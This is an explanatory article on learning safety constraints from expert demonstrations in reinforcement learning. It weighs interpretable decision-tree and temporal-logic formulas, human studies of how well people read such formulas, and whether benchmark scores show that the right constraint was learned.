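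Intersection also makes some errors more likely. Suppose five networks each wrongly permit a given part of the obstacle 2 per cent of the time, independently. The combined constraint permits it if any one of them does, which happens almost 10 per cent of the time. False alarms nearly disappear, since all five networks would have to wrongly forbid the same safe state, but for a safety rule that does not justify missing more of the obstacle.

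There seems to be no published test of the intersection as of December 2026. The closest work, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), concerns rewards. It builds on earlier results that a learned reward transfers to new dynamics if the expert demonstrated the task under sufficiently different ones. Its algorithm first cycles through all the available dynamics, then selects those under which demonstrations would most reduce its uncertainty. This needed significantly fewer demonstrations in the paper's experiments. A similar method might help choose which vehicles to record when learning a constraint, but the paper's guarantees do not cover that case.

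Another way to separate the rule from the dynamics is to give the algorithm the dynamics, as Chou and colleagues did in 2018. Their algorithm considers only trajectories that the vehicle could physically have followed, and it counts a state as proven unsafe only if every constraint that fits the data forbids it. If the dynamics are accurate and the representation is fine enough, the true failure set is one of those constraints, so a state that is in the tube but outside the failure set cannot count as proven unsafe. They tested the algorithm on a robot that can change its velocity instantly, a robot with momentum and a car with a limited turning rate. The set of states it proved unsafe was usually much smaller than the true failure set. Choosing the smoothest set that fit the data brought the error for the car close to zero, but that set included some places outside the obstacle.

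Zhang and colleagues' 2026 method uses a learned motion model instead, so the constraint depends on that model's accuracy. For rules of known form, they analyse how errors in the model affect the result. When the form is unknown, their training also raises the cost of harmless steps on the way to a violation, so the learned region could still extend beyond the failure set. For robots that share a space, *Inverse Safety Filtering* (2026) models the safety filter that turns another robot's constraint into that robot's actions.

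Qadri and colleagues also propose learning the constraint from features that do not depend on the dynamics. For the car, the only feature could be its distance from the nearest tree. Without speed as an input, the network cannot represent stopping distances. If the experts sometimes creep past a tree at a distance of 1 metre, the network has to permit that distance at all speeds, and the agent must work out when to brake. The learned rule is then close to "do not touch the tree". If all the experts drive fast and stay 10 metres away, the network will probably forbid everything closer than that.

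*Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) describes a system that separates the rule from the dynamics in roughly this way. Its constraints limit distances involving points tracked in video, and a separate learned model predicts how the points will move. In principle, engineers could keep the distance limits and replace the motion model when they change robots. But the planner would then rely on the new model to stay within those limits, and the paper notes that small errors in each predicted step can add up to a violation.

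## Do decision trees and logic formulas make the constraint readable?

A rule about named quantities, such as speed or distance, is easier to check than the weights of a network, so some researchers design the algorithm to output a decision tree or a logical formula. In a workshop paper, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) aim to make constraints in environments with many state dimensions as readable as a list of forbidden states. The same group's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* extracts rules from human trajectories with inductive logic programming, a search for general rules that fit a set of examples. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023), also from this group, uses decision trees to get readable rules in continuous spaces.

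### Fitting boxes around the expert's data

A decision tree sorts cases by checking one quantity at a time. Ordinary trees learn from examples of both permitted and forbidden behaviour, but a one-class tree learns from a single kind, which here is the expert's. The method of Baert and colleagues has five steps:

1. Describe every state-action pair in the demonstrations by a fixed set of features, such as position or speed.
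2. Estimate how densely the data cover the range of each feature, and cut the range into intervals around the peaks. Split on the feature that gives the cleanest division, then repeat inside each interval. The result is a set of boxes around the expert's data.
3. Write everything outside the boxes as a formula. Each forbidden region is a list of comparisons joined by "and", and the regions are joined by "or".
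4. Train an agent that pays a cost of 1 whenever it is in a forbidden region.
5. Delete the conditions that the agent rarely broke during training.

In their small example, an agent has to get from (0.1, 0.1), near the bottom left of a map, to (0.9, 0.9), near the top right, without entering a forbidden rectangle. The experts' paths fit into two boxes, a flat one along the bottom and a tall one on the right. The formula starts with six conditions, and one is left after pruning:

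| Forbidden region | After pruning |
|---|---|
| x below 0.1 | deleted |
| x above 0.9 | deleted |
| x from 0.1 to 0.7 and y below 0.1 | deleted |
| x from 0.1 to 0.7 and y above 0.3 | kept |
| x from 0.7 to 0.9 and y below 0.1 | deleted |
| x from 0.7 to 0.9 and y above 0.9 | deleted |

An agent that doesn't know the rule cuts the corner on its way to the goal, so it often enters the region above the flat box. It has little reason to enter the other five.

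Without pruning, the tree forbids everything the experts did not do. Pruning adds the comparison with a reward-seeking agent that other ICRL methods make from the start, so it affects which rule is learned as well as the formula's length. It can also delete a genuine rule. At the threshold of 0.001 that Baert and colleagues use for their published formulas, pruning would remove a condition that the agent broke once in every 2,000 checks, however serious the violation. It can also remove a condition that is irrelevant to this goal but might matter for another.

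The remaining rule is easy to read, but reading it does not show whether it is correct. The rule has no upper limit on y. If all the experts took the lower route, it would be the same whether the obstacle ended at y = 0.6 or reached the top of the map.

Baert and colleagues also justify the method by the principle that mixtures of safe policies are safe. This principle applies to convex sets, which contain every point between any two of their members. A union of boxes is not always convex, although they state that it is. In their example, (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) both lie in the permitted boxes, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), is forbidden. The guarantee for mixtures therefore does not extend to these trees.

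### The formulas for harder tasks

In the PointGoal task, a simulated robot has to reach a goal, and the true constraint is to stay out of hazardous areas. The task has 20 features: the robot's acceleration and velocity along two axes, and 16 sensor readings, each of which rises towards 1 as a hazard gets closer in one direction. Even after pruning, the learned formula has six conditions with a single comparison and about a dozen longer ones, for more than 70 comparisons in total.

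Each condition can be put into words. One forbids a reading above 0.66 in direction 15 when directions 0 and 1 are both fairly clear. Another raises that limit to 0.81 when a hazard is closer in direction 1. It is hard to see why the robot should be allowed nearer to one hazard when there is another beside it. The difference may come from the paths the experts happened to take or from how the robot moves. The formula also forbids a reading above 1.0 in direction 3, which looks impossible because the readings stop at 1. But the condition survived pruning, so the agent must have broken it sometimes, and the printed 1.0 is presumably rounded.

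Baert and colleagues also learned a formula from human drivers on German motorways. Its features are the car's speed along and across the road, its distances to six neighbouring vehicles and its distances to the two road edges. After pruning, the formula has eight single limits and roughly as many longer conditions. Under the last condition, a car in the right-hand lane breaks the rule if the left lane is empty for more than about 345 metres ahead and 326 metres behind. Baert and colleagues call it debatable whether pushing the car to the left like this is desirable, and German traffic law generally requires drivers to keep right. The formula helped them catch a likely error that they could hardly have found by looking at a network's weights.

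However, the English summary of the rule leaves out a requirement. The printed rule applies only if a neighbouring vehicle in the car's own lane is at least 220 metres away.

A reader can find other problems in the same formula. It forbids any speed below 20.67 metres per second, or about 74 kilometres per hour, so a car that slows down for a traffic jam breaks the rule. It also sets a minimum distance of 18.83 metres to the vehicle in front, regardless of speed. At the maximum permitted speed of 47.47 metres per second, the car covers that distance in 0.4 seconds. The plots of Gaurav and colleagues, also based on data from drivers on a German motorway, showed a gap of three to four seconds.

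Boxes are a poor fit for rules in which one quantity depends on another. Suppose drivers should keep a gap of two seconds, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second and 94 metres at 47 metres per second. Plotted against speed, the required gap is a sloping line, which a tree can only approximate with a staircase. It needs about six steps to stay within 5 metres of the line, and 27 to stay within 1 metre. The backward reachable tube of a braking car has a curved edge, which a tree must also approximate with steps.

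More steps require a deeper tree. If every split produces two intervals, a tree of depth 3 has up to 8 boxes and one of depth 6 has up to 64. Baert and colleagues found that deeper trees gave more restrictive formulas, under which agents stayed closer to the expert's behaviour and tended to incur less true cost. The depth that gives the shortest formula may therefore be too shallow to keep the agent safe. But Baert and colleagues also warn that a deeper tree's formula may be too strict, which can lower the reward, and they illustrate this with a task in which a two-wheeled robot pushes a box. They chose the best depth separately for each environment.

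### Rules about order and time

The conditions in these formulas apply to one step at a time, as does the cost $c(s,a)$. Some rules, however, depend on what happened earlier. Suppose a robot must stay out of a blue area until it has visited a green one. The same move into the blue area is forbidden before the visit and allowed afterwards, but $c(s,a)$ gives it the same cost both times. Engineers could add "has visited green" to the state, but only if they already knew it mattered.

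Temporal logic can express such rules with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Baert and colleagues named it as a next step in 2023, and Baert (2025), in *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior*, devotes a chapter to learning temporal task specifications. Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, learn temporal constraints while training agents to earn a known reward. One of the rules they planted was to avoid red areas always and blue ones until reaching green:

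$$\text{always}\,(d_{\text{red}}>0.2)\ \text{ and }\ \big[\,d_{\text{blue}}>0.25\ \text{ until }\ d_{\text{green}}<0.08\,\big]$$

Here each $d$ is the distance to the nearest area of that colour.

The algorithm alternates between finding a formula and training an agent. It finds formulas with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and builds new ones from the best. The initial candidates are short formulas such as "always A" or "A until B". There are 860 of these for a state with ten dimensions, but the implementation uses only a sample. The genetic algorithm creates new candidates by swapping parts between two formulas or by inserting, replacing or deleting a part, and a separate search sets the numerical thresholds. A candidate scores well if many runs by earlier agents violate it, but it loses points for length and scores zero if even one demonstration violates it.

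The algorithm then trains an agent to earn as much reward as possible while satisfying the best formula. The agent's state includes how much of the formula it has completed, such as whether it has already reached green. After several rounds, the algorithm returns the formula whose agent acts most like the expert.

As in Scobee and Sastry's greedy search, a single demonstration that violates the true constraint rules out the correct formula, and the final selection cannot distinguish between formulas that lead to the same behaviour.

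Cho and colleagues compared their method with five others on two navigation tasks, a wiping task and a task in which a gripper inserts a peg into a shallow hole. Three of the five, including those of Anwar and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, use neural networks to learn per-step constraints. The other two imitate experts by dividing a task into stages. In new environments, agents trained with the five competing methods broke the true rule in more than 85.9 per cent of runs, with one exception in the wiping task. Cho and colleagues' method had the lowest violation rate in every task, but its rate in the peg task was still 63.3 per cent. They explain that most of these violations were tiny, and that their training procedure treats the formula as a soft constraint.

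The comparison shows that these tasks need rules that depend on earlier steps, but it gives less evidence about how formulas compare with networks. A per-step constraint could not have expressed the planted rules, however well it was trained.

Cho and colleagues also separated errors in the formula from errors in training. For one learned formula per task, they collected 1,000 runs that fully satisfied it and counted how many broke the true rule:

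| Planted rule | Runs that broke it |
|---|---|
| Avoid red always, and blue until green | 1.3% |
| Visit red, green and blue in that order | 18.5% |
| Press on the surface only between two points | 0% |
| Keep the peg in contact while inserting it | 11.2% |

The learned formulas resemble the true ones, but they take some effort to read. For the rule about red and blue areas, the algorithm returned

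$$\big[\,\text{always}\,(d_{\text{red}}>0.205)\ \text{ and }\ d_{\text{blue}}>0.267\,\big]\ \text{ until }\ d_{\text{green}}<0.081$$

Because "always" covers the rest of the run, the robot must avoid red throughout unless it starts at green. A quick reader might instead think that the robot may enter red areas after it reaches green, because the red condition now comes before "until". For the rule about visiting three areas, the learned formula has the form "(eventually blue, until green) until red". It requires the robot to visit red first, although it lists the colours in reverse. At every step before the robot reaches red, green must still lie ahead, and at every step before green, blue must still lie ahead. Someone who worked this out might reasonably approve the formula, but 18.5 per cent of the runs that satisfied it broke the true rule.

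Social norms have exceptions and sometimes conflict. *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Deane and Ray, 2025) infers weighted logical constraints, partly to handle these conflicts. The weights make the rules more flexible, but a reader then has to compare the weights to know which rule prevails.

### Rules written by language models

Language models can write rules as code or logical formulas. The closest such work to ICRL, *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), learns reward functions. A language model writes them as code and improves their fit to expert trajectories through an evolutionary search. People can read and run the resulting code. A similar search could in principle produce constraint functions, but it would still need a way to choose among the many constraints that explain the same demonstrations.

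Other systems start from a written description of the rule. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), a language model writes a Python function that returns 1 for unsafe observations and 0 for safe ones. The model is prompted to be "a little more conservative" and to count some near-violations as unsafe, so the function is readable but over-strict by design. This approach also requires someone to describe the rule first, and people use ICRL mainly when they can't do that.

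*AutoSpec* (2026) starts with safety rules that experts wrote for language-model agents, such as a ban on a command that deletes files. It refines them with inductive logic programming, using examples that people labelled safe or unsafe. According to the paper, hand-written rules are easy to audit but tend to be so broad that they block harmless actions or so narrow that they miss new dangers.

Fluent formulas can also be wrong. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on software requirements. One required a navigation system to use a weighted average unless certain conditions occurred. GPT-4o treated "unless" as a simple negation and left out the "until" operator, so the formula no longer expressed that the average applies only until those conditions occur. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but still make some. *Automatic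 Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) sorted the errors in its incorrect translations, some of which had several, and found 32 cases of missing logic and 29 of a badly formulated proposition. In 23 cases, the formula could be true even though the system had broken the requirement. This last error is especially serious in a safety check, because the check would approve the violation.

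### Features chosen by hand

A formula is readable only if its features mean something to the reader, and in all these systems people choose the features. Baert and colleagues gave the tree "distance to the right edge of the road" as a ready-made number. The choice of features limits which rules the formula can express, as it did with the two inputs behind Gaurav and colleagues' motorway plots. For example, the tree's features don't include other vehicles' speeds. For the peg task, Cho and colleagues added the distances from the edge of the peg to the hole and to the gripper's jaw, and both appear in the true rule. Every method in their comparison received the same features related to the true constraints. This made the comparison fair in this respect, but it did not test whether an algorithm can discover which quantities matter.

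Work with language models often sets this problem aside too. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) gives the model the complete set of variables for each task, because the paper is about writing constraints rather than identifying symbols. If a robot has only a camera, someone first has to turn the image into quantities such as "distance to the nearest person", usually with another neural network. A formula over these quantities can look clear even when the network computes them incorrectly.

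### Can people check a formula?

A formula can be called interpretable because it is short enough to read, or because people understand it well enough to predict what an agent will do under it. Checking a constraint requires prediction, because a person has to notice that some behaviour satisfies the formula but is unacceptable, or that the formula forbids something harmless. Neither Baert and colleagues nor Cho and colleagues report asking anyone else to read their formulas. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

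Siu and colleagues then ran such a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each person judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. In each case, they saw a starting position and a formula in signal temporal logic, which can set time windows such as "at every step from 0 to 30". They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

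Participants got 45 per cent right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the formulas were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants leaned towards that answer, and most of their answers were right when the formula was valid but wrong when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan instead of considering all the plans that the formula allowed. This error is especially serious in a safety check, because it means approving formulas that permit harm.

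Some participants saw a case as a raw formula, others as indented English text or a decision tree. Many preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Formula length had no significant effect on accuracy either, but the longest formula had only 49 symbols, and the PointGoal formula is much longer, with 70 or more comparisons.

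Making people work through examples might help. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 55 adults in a similar game with two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. One group just answered. Two other groups first had to draw runs that satisfied the formula. They needed three winning runs to call it valid or one losing run to call it invalid. In one of these two groups, a program also rejected any run that broke the formula.

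Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The group that answered without drawing runs scored 62 per cent, and the groups that drew runs scored 66 per cent without feedback and 67 per cent with it. These differences were not significant, although drawing runs took roughly twice as long. Without feedback, 34 per cent of the runs that people drew did not satisfy the formula. When a formula was invalid, people had drawn correct runs more often when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. Those who answered wrongly had probably found real winning runs and concluded that losing was impossible. One participant used a better strategy and imagined a robot that was trying to get caught.

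Both studies used an abstract game and many beginners, and Hurley and colleagues expect people who know the task well to be more useful participants. The test was also demanding, because a person has to consider every run that a formula allows. Results are better on narrower tasks. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), students and researchers who knew temporal logic judged whether a single run satisfied a formula. According to Siu and colleagues, they were right more often than the participants in the capture-the-flag study, though they too had common misconceptions, for example about "until". Asking to see a certain kind of behaviour is also easier than ruling out every bad one. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) found that people with no training in logic could use an interface to build temporal-logic queries about an agent's behaviour and understand the results.

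Tools that generate examples can also help experts. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a debugger that shows users examples of what a formula means, so they can compare it with what they intended. The researchers have backgrounds in logic, and they too found the debugger useful while writing formulas for driving scenarios.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that learns a formula without requiring users to read any. The program keeps a set of candidate formulas, finds a run that one allows and another forbids, and asks the user whether that run is acceptable. Each answer eliminates at least one candidate. Suppose a robot must deliver each object before it picks up the next. The program might show a run with two pickups followed by one delivery, and the user's "no"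 would eliminate every formula that allows that run.

In tests on 36 target formulas, the program identified every target when it compared all the remaining candidates, which numbered up to 5.1 million. On average it needed fewer than seven answers beyond an initial ten labelled runs. However, a simulated teacher that knew the target gave all the answers, so the tests don't show how well the method works with people, who make mistakes and may be unsure about borderline runs. The method can find a rule only if the available features can express it. A person who labels runs would judge them by the rule they want the robot to follow, so where an expert's habits differ from that rule, the labels would lead to the intended constraint rather than the true one.

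## Do good test scores show that the right constraint was learned?

People cannot read a constraint network and often misjudge formulas, so most evidence about learned constraints comes from tests. Zhang and colleagues point out that ICRL methods have few theoretical guarantees about how accurately they recover a constraint. Most test scores measure how an agent behaves after training on the constraint, and only a few measure the constraint itself.

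### What the usual measures compare

| Measure | What the tester looks at | Needs the true constraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | How often the trained agent breaks the true rule | Yes |
| Reward in the true environment | How much reward the agent collects before it breaks the rule | Yes |
| Squared error | The gap between learned and true costs, point by point | Yes |
| Similarity of state visits | Whether the agent goes where the expert went | No |
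| Expert satisfaction | How many demonstrations obey the learned constraint | No |
| Accidents | How often the agent collides or leaves the road | No |

Papers define the violation rate differently. Liu and colleagues' benchmark uses the share of runs that contain a violation, while Anwar and colleagues use the average number of violations per step. An agent that breaks the rule once in every run of 1,000 steps has a violation rate of 100 per cent under the first definition and 0.1 per cent under the second.

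A low violation rate can also come from a constraint that is too strict. When Liu and colleagues added a moderate amount of noise to the robots' movements, agents trained with two of the methods broke the rule less often. They attribute this to the noise making the learned constraints stricter. Measuring reward is meant to expose this problem, but reward also depends on how well the agent was trained. In some of the easier tasks, agents trained on a learned constraint did better than the artificial expert trained on the true one.

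Gaurav and colleagues compute the squared error by averaging the squared difference between learned and true cost over an even grid of the network's inputs. On their 7-by-7 maps, where the true cost is 0 or 1, one completely wrong cell adds about 0.02 to the error. Every cell counts equally, whether or not an agent would ever go there.

This measure doesn't distinguish between a boundary in the wrong place and a small difference in cost across the right boundary. A network that gives every cell a cost of 0.5 has learned nothing, and its error is 0.25. A network that gives permitted cells 0.49 and forbidden ones 0.51 has an error of 0.24, although a cut-off of 0.5 would classify every cell correctly. The measure also counts a constraint that correctly marks the backward reachable tube as wrong wherever the tube extends beyond the failure set.

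Gaurav and colleagues compare state visits by counting how often the expert and the agent visit each point of the same grid, then computing the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. This is roughly how far the agent's visits would have to move to match the expert's. The comparison needs only demonstrations, so it works for real drivers too.

However, matching the expert is also the aim of training. Gaurav and colleagues' algorithm stops training early once the visit distance falls below a tolerance, so a low distance mainly shows that training achieved its aim.

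Expert satisfaction, which Gaurav and colleagues track during training, can also be measured without knowing the true constraint. But a constraint that forbids nothing would score 100 per cent.

### Behaviour and constraint scored side by side

Gaurav and colleagues built the rules into six simulated tasks, so they could score both the agent's behaviour and the learned constraint. They compared their soft-constraint method with the hard-constraint method of Anwar and colleagues and a baseline adapted from imitation learning. Each entry below gives the learned constraint's squared error, then the visit distance, averaged over five training runs. Lower is better for both.

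| Task | Imitation baseline | Hard-constraint method | Soft-constraint method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 / 1.76 | 0.11 / 1.73 | 0.08 / 0.36 |
| Grid B | 0.25 / 1.29 | 0.21 / 2.15 | 0.04 / 1.26 |
| Cart-pole, move right | 0.12 / 1.80 | 0.21 / 12.32 | 0.02 / 1.63 |
| Cart-pole, stay in the middle | 0.25 / 7.23 | 0.27 / 13.21 | 0.08 / 3.04 |
| Ant | 0.17 / 8.02 | 0.41 / 9.50 | 0.07 / 6.84 |
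| Half-Cheetah | 0.20 / 14.38 | 0.35 / 7.50 | 0.05 / 10.16 |

On Grid B, the imitation baseline and the soft-constraint method match the expert almost equally well, but the baseline's constraint error is equivalent to getting about twelve of the 49 cells completely wrong, compared with two for the soft-constraint method. Some of the baseline's larger error probably comes from spreading the cost too thinly rather than putting it in the wrong cells, because Gaurav and colleagues report that it found the right constraint in most of these tasks but with a more diffuse cost. Even so, someone would have to choose a cut-off to turn those costs into a rule, and the visit distance can't be used to choose it.

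On Grid A, the hard-constraint and soft-constraint methods learn similar constraints, with errors of 0.11 and 0.08, a difference of about one and a half cells. Yet their visit distances are 1.73 and 0.36. One wrong cell can change the agent's whole route if it lies on the best path. The two methods also train their agents differently, so the hard-constraint method's poor match may not come from its constraint at all.

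The Ant results are more worrying. The planted rule forbids about two-fifths of the positions that Gaurav and colleagues scored, so a function that forbids nothing would have an error of about 0.40. The hard-constraint method's error was 0.41. Its visit distance of 9.50 was the worst of the three, but the distances varied by up to 2.8 between training runs, so it is hard to distinguish from the imitation baseline's 8.02. Someone who saw only the visit distances could easily miss that the hard-constraint method had learned a useless constraint.

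On Half-Cheetah, another simulated robot, the hard-constraint method matched the expert better than the soft-constraint method, although its constraint error was seven times as large. The visit distances varied so much that this ranking could be due to chance. Gaurav and colleagues attribute the ranking to how the agents were trained, and expect their own constraint to produce better behaviour with a better training procedure.

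They also made Grid A slippery, so that some moves went in a random direction. With a 10 per cent chance of slipping, the constraint error fell from 0.08 to 0.02, while the visit distance stayed about the same (0.36 without slipping and 0.45 with it). They attribute the lower error to the slipping agent entering more cells, which leads the algorithm to learn to avoid more of them. With a 50 per cent chance, the constraint error was 0.08 again, but the visit distance had risen to 1.29. The match was therefore close without slipping and poor with a 50 per cent chance of it, although the constraint error was the same.

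Behaviour is still some evidence about the constraint. In 15 of the table's 18 comparisons between two methods on the same task, the method with the smaller visit distance also had the smaller constraint error. But 11 of those 15 involve the soft-constraint method, which was best on nearly everything. Between the other two methods, the two measures agreed on four of the six tasks.

Liu and colleagues found a similar gap in their benchmark's grid worlds. Most of the algorithms they tested learned policies that matched the expert's well, but the recovered constraints differed significantly from the planted ones. In most settings the recovered constraints forbade too much, even though two of the algorithms include a term that penalises large constraints.

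### Moving the constraint to a new task or robot

A constraint that forbids everything except the expert's usual path produces perfect behaviour on the expert's own task. Its error shows up when an agent has to do a different task, so testing transfer is a better way to check whether the right constraint was learned.

Anwar and colleagues ran such a test with constraints learned from the Ant. On the Ant itself, their method and the imitation baseline both reached the expert's level. They then used the learned constraints to train two new agents, an Ant with two disabled legs and a simple Point robot whose task is to move in a circle. The new agents reached the expert's level only with the constraint from Anwar and colleagues' method. With the imitation baseline's constraint, they earned less reward than an agent trained without any constraint, whose runs ended as soon as it broke the rule.

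The agents that failed never broke the rule, so a tester who counted only violations would have given them a perfect score. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the baseline's constraint forbids too many state-action pairs.

Their own method's successful transfer to other robots is better evidence than a good score on the original Ant, though each transfer has a limitation. For the Point robot, they retrained the constraint on two position coordinates, so the network could not rely on the Ant's joints or speed. The damaged Ant could use the original inputs, but its body is much like that of the robot used for the demonstrations.

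Baert and colleagues moved their decision-tree formulas between two robots, Point and Car, and two tasks. In Goal the robot has to reach a location, and in Push it has to push a box there. All four combinations have the same true rule, which is to stay out of hazardous areas, so a correct formula should work equally well in each. Each entry gives the reward, then the true cost.

| Formula learned from | Used for Point, Goal | Point, Push | Car, Goal | Car, Push |
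|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 13.9 / 27.9 | 0.6 / 54.5 | 4.9 / 35.1 | 0.7 / 47.4 |
| Point, Push | 0.5 / 4.5 | 0.6 / 26.2 | 0.1 / 6.5 | 0.4 / 18.7 |
| Car, Goal | 12.2 / 41.0 | 0.9 / 50.3 | 15.1 / 33.7 | 0.7 / 48.7 |
| Car, Push | 0.1 / 13.9 | 0.5 / 25.7 | 0.3 / 14.4 | 0.5 / 24.6 |

For the Point robot, using the Goal formula in Push raises the cost from 26.2 to 54.5 without any gain in reward, so the formula is too lax. Using the Push formula in Goal cuts the cost from 27.9 to 4.5, but the reward falls from 13.9 to 0.5, so that formula is too strict. With each formula, the reward and cost had been close to the expert's on the task it was learned from, and those scores did not reveal either error.

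The poor Push demonstrations probably explain part of this. Even an agent that knows the true constraint does badly at pushing the box, so the tree learned from an expert that rarely succeeded.

Formulas transferred better between robots on the same task, but the results were uneven. With the Car's formula for the Goal task, the Point robot earned most of its usual reward but at a higher cost, while the Car earned a third of its usual reward with the Point robot's formula. Some loss of performance would not prove a formula wrong, because the states from which a violation is unavoidable differ between robots.

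### Rules that a person could have written

Liu and colleagues set the rules in their benchmark themselves, and they normally leave out every demonstration in which the artificial expert breaks one. Each rule in the robot and motorway tasks is a single inequality that a person could write in one line of code. Half-Cheetah, Ant and Walker must keep their x-coordinate at −3 or above, Swimmer must keep it at 0.5 or below, and a cart that balances a pole must stay at −0.015 or above. The motorway tasks set a maximum speed of 40 metres per second and a minimum gap of 20 metres, and one test combines the two.

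A rule that is easy to write can still be hard to learn. The Ant's rule depends on only one of its 113 state variables, but the algorithm isn't given that information. Agents trained with the benchmark's own method, which learns a distribution of scores for each state-action pair, broke the Ant's rule in 2 per cent of runs. On the motorway, they broke the speed rule in 24 per cent of runs and the distance rule in 31 per cent. They broke the cart's rule in 39 per cent and Swimmer's in 59 per cent.

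The imitation baseline had the lowest violation rates on the motorway, at 14 per cent for speed and 19 per cent for distance. But its cars left the road much more often than the other methods' cars, and its rewards were by far the worst. Leaving the road ends a run early, which gives the car less time to break the speed limit and may partly explain the low speed violation rate.

Liu and colleagues chose the limits by experiment, so that an agent that ignores a rule tends to break it and an agent that knows the rule can obey it. A test needs this contrast to measure anything, but choosing limits this way favours rules that strongly affect behaviour. Many real rules rarely conflict with earning reward, so demonstrations contain much less evidence of them.

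On the motorway, this search led away from realistic limits. Cars in the recordings average about 30 metres per second, so the common advice to keep a two-second gap would require 60 metres. When Liu and colleagues tried distances of 40 and 60 metres, even an agent trained on the true constraint drove badly, often leaving the road to keep its distance. They settled on 20 metres, which is two-thirds of a second at the average speed. Speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second did not work either, because the car started many scenarios already above the limit.

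Success on planted inequalities is evidence that an algorithm can learn rules nobody can write down only if how hard a rule is to write has little to do with how hard it is to learn. But a short formula usually describes a simple boundary, which takes fewer demonstrations to learn, even though the algorithm never sees the formula and so gets no direct help from its length.

The results of Gaurav and colleagues also suggest that success on simple rules may not carry over to more complex ones. They point out that Anwar and colleagues had demonstrated their method only on rules with a single condition. In the first cart-pole task, where the cart must stay to the right of 0.2, the method found the correct constraint. In the second, where the cart may not move right when it is beyond 1, or left when it is beyond −1, the method's error was 0.27, slightly worse than the error from assigning a cost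 of 0.5 everywhere. Gaurav and colleagues add that more careful tuning for each task might have helped, so the extra condition may not be the only reason for the high error.

Liu and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stepping stone to tasks with more complicated constraints. Testers could set harder rules, such as a gap that depends on speed and weather, and still compute every score. Cho and colleagues have partly done this with their temporal rules. But simple rules remain common in tests. Zhang and colleagues' paper of October 2026 uses the Ant with its limit at −3, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, from May 2026, tests its method on a grid where the rule is to stay out of water.

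### Scores for real drivers

When the demonstrations come from people, testers have to use measures that don't require knowing the true constraint. To test their motorway formula, Baert and colleagues counted collisions and cars that left the road. Agents trained on the formula crashed and left the road less often than an agent trained without constraints. They also did better than an agent whose designers had added penalties for exactly these two events, and they collected more reward than either agent.

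These results are good and concern outcomes that people care about, but the formula behind them also pushes cars out of the right-hand lane and forbids driving below 74 kilometres per hour. These errors do not necessarily cause collisions in free-flowing traffic, so the accident counts did not reveal them. Baert and colleagues noticed the lane problem by reading the formula.

### Scores from 2026

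*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) compares several methods on harder rules. The demonstrations are 40 runs of each of four simulated tasks, controlled by people using a keyboard. None of the runs incurred any cost.

The SafeQIL algorithm does not produce a constraint function. It trains a classifier to estimate how likely each state is to appear in the demonstrations. The agent receives the task reward in familiar states and a penalty in unfamiliar ones. Training also discourages it from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than the expert's action in a similar state. Testers can therefore score only the agent's behaviour, because there is no learned constraint to compare with the true one.

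Each entry below gives the reward, then the true cost. The second column shows an agent trained with SAC, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that SafeQIL builds on. The last column shows the method that Liu and colleagues introduced with their benchmark.

| Task | People | SAC without constraints | SafeQIL | Benchmark's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 |
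| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 |
| Push a box | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 |

SafeQIL's cost was 30 to 92 per cent lower than SAC's on every task. But people incurred no cost, and on three of the four tasks they also collected more reward than SafeQIL.

Papadopoulos and Vouros also tested the method of Anwar and colleagues, which trains its agents with PPO instead of SAC. On the first task, the learned constraint seems to have had almost no effect. PPO had a cost of 62.6 and a reward of 23.2 with the constraint, compared with 61.0 and 23.6 without constraints and with the same settings. SAC without constraints had a lower cost, 49.2, but this difference seems to come mostly from the algorithm. With other settings, the method's average cost fell to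 42.8, but it varied by 35 between training runs and the agents earned no reward on average. The same method had reached the expert's level on the Ant's single inequality.

It is hard to tell from these scores whether the constraint or the training was at fault. On the box task, even SAC without constraints earned only 1.5, compared with 7.5 for people, so training fails at the task itself. The comparison does not include an agent trained on the true costs, which would have helped to separate the two causes, as such an agent does in Liu and colleagues' benchmark.

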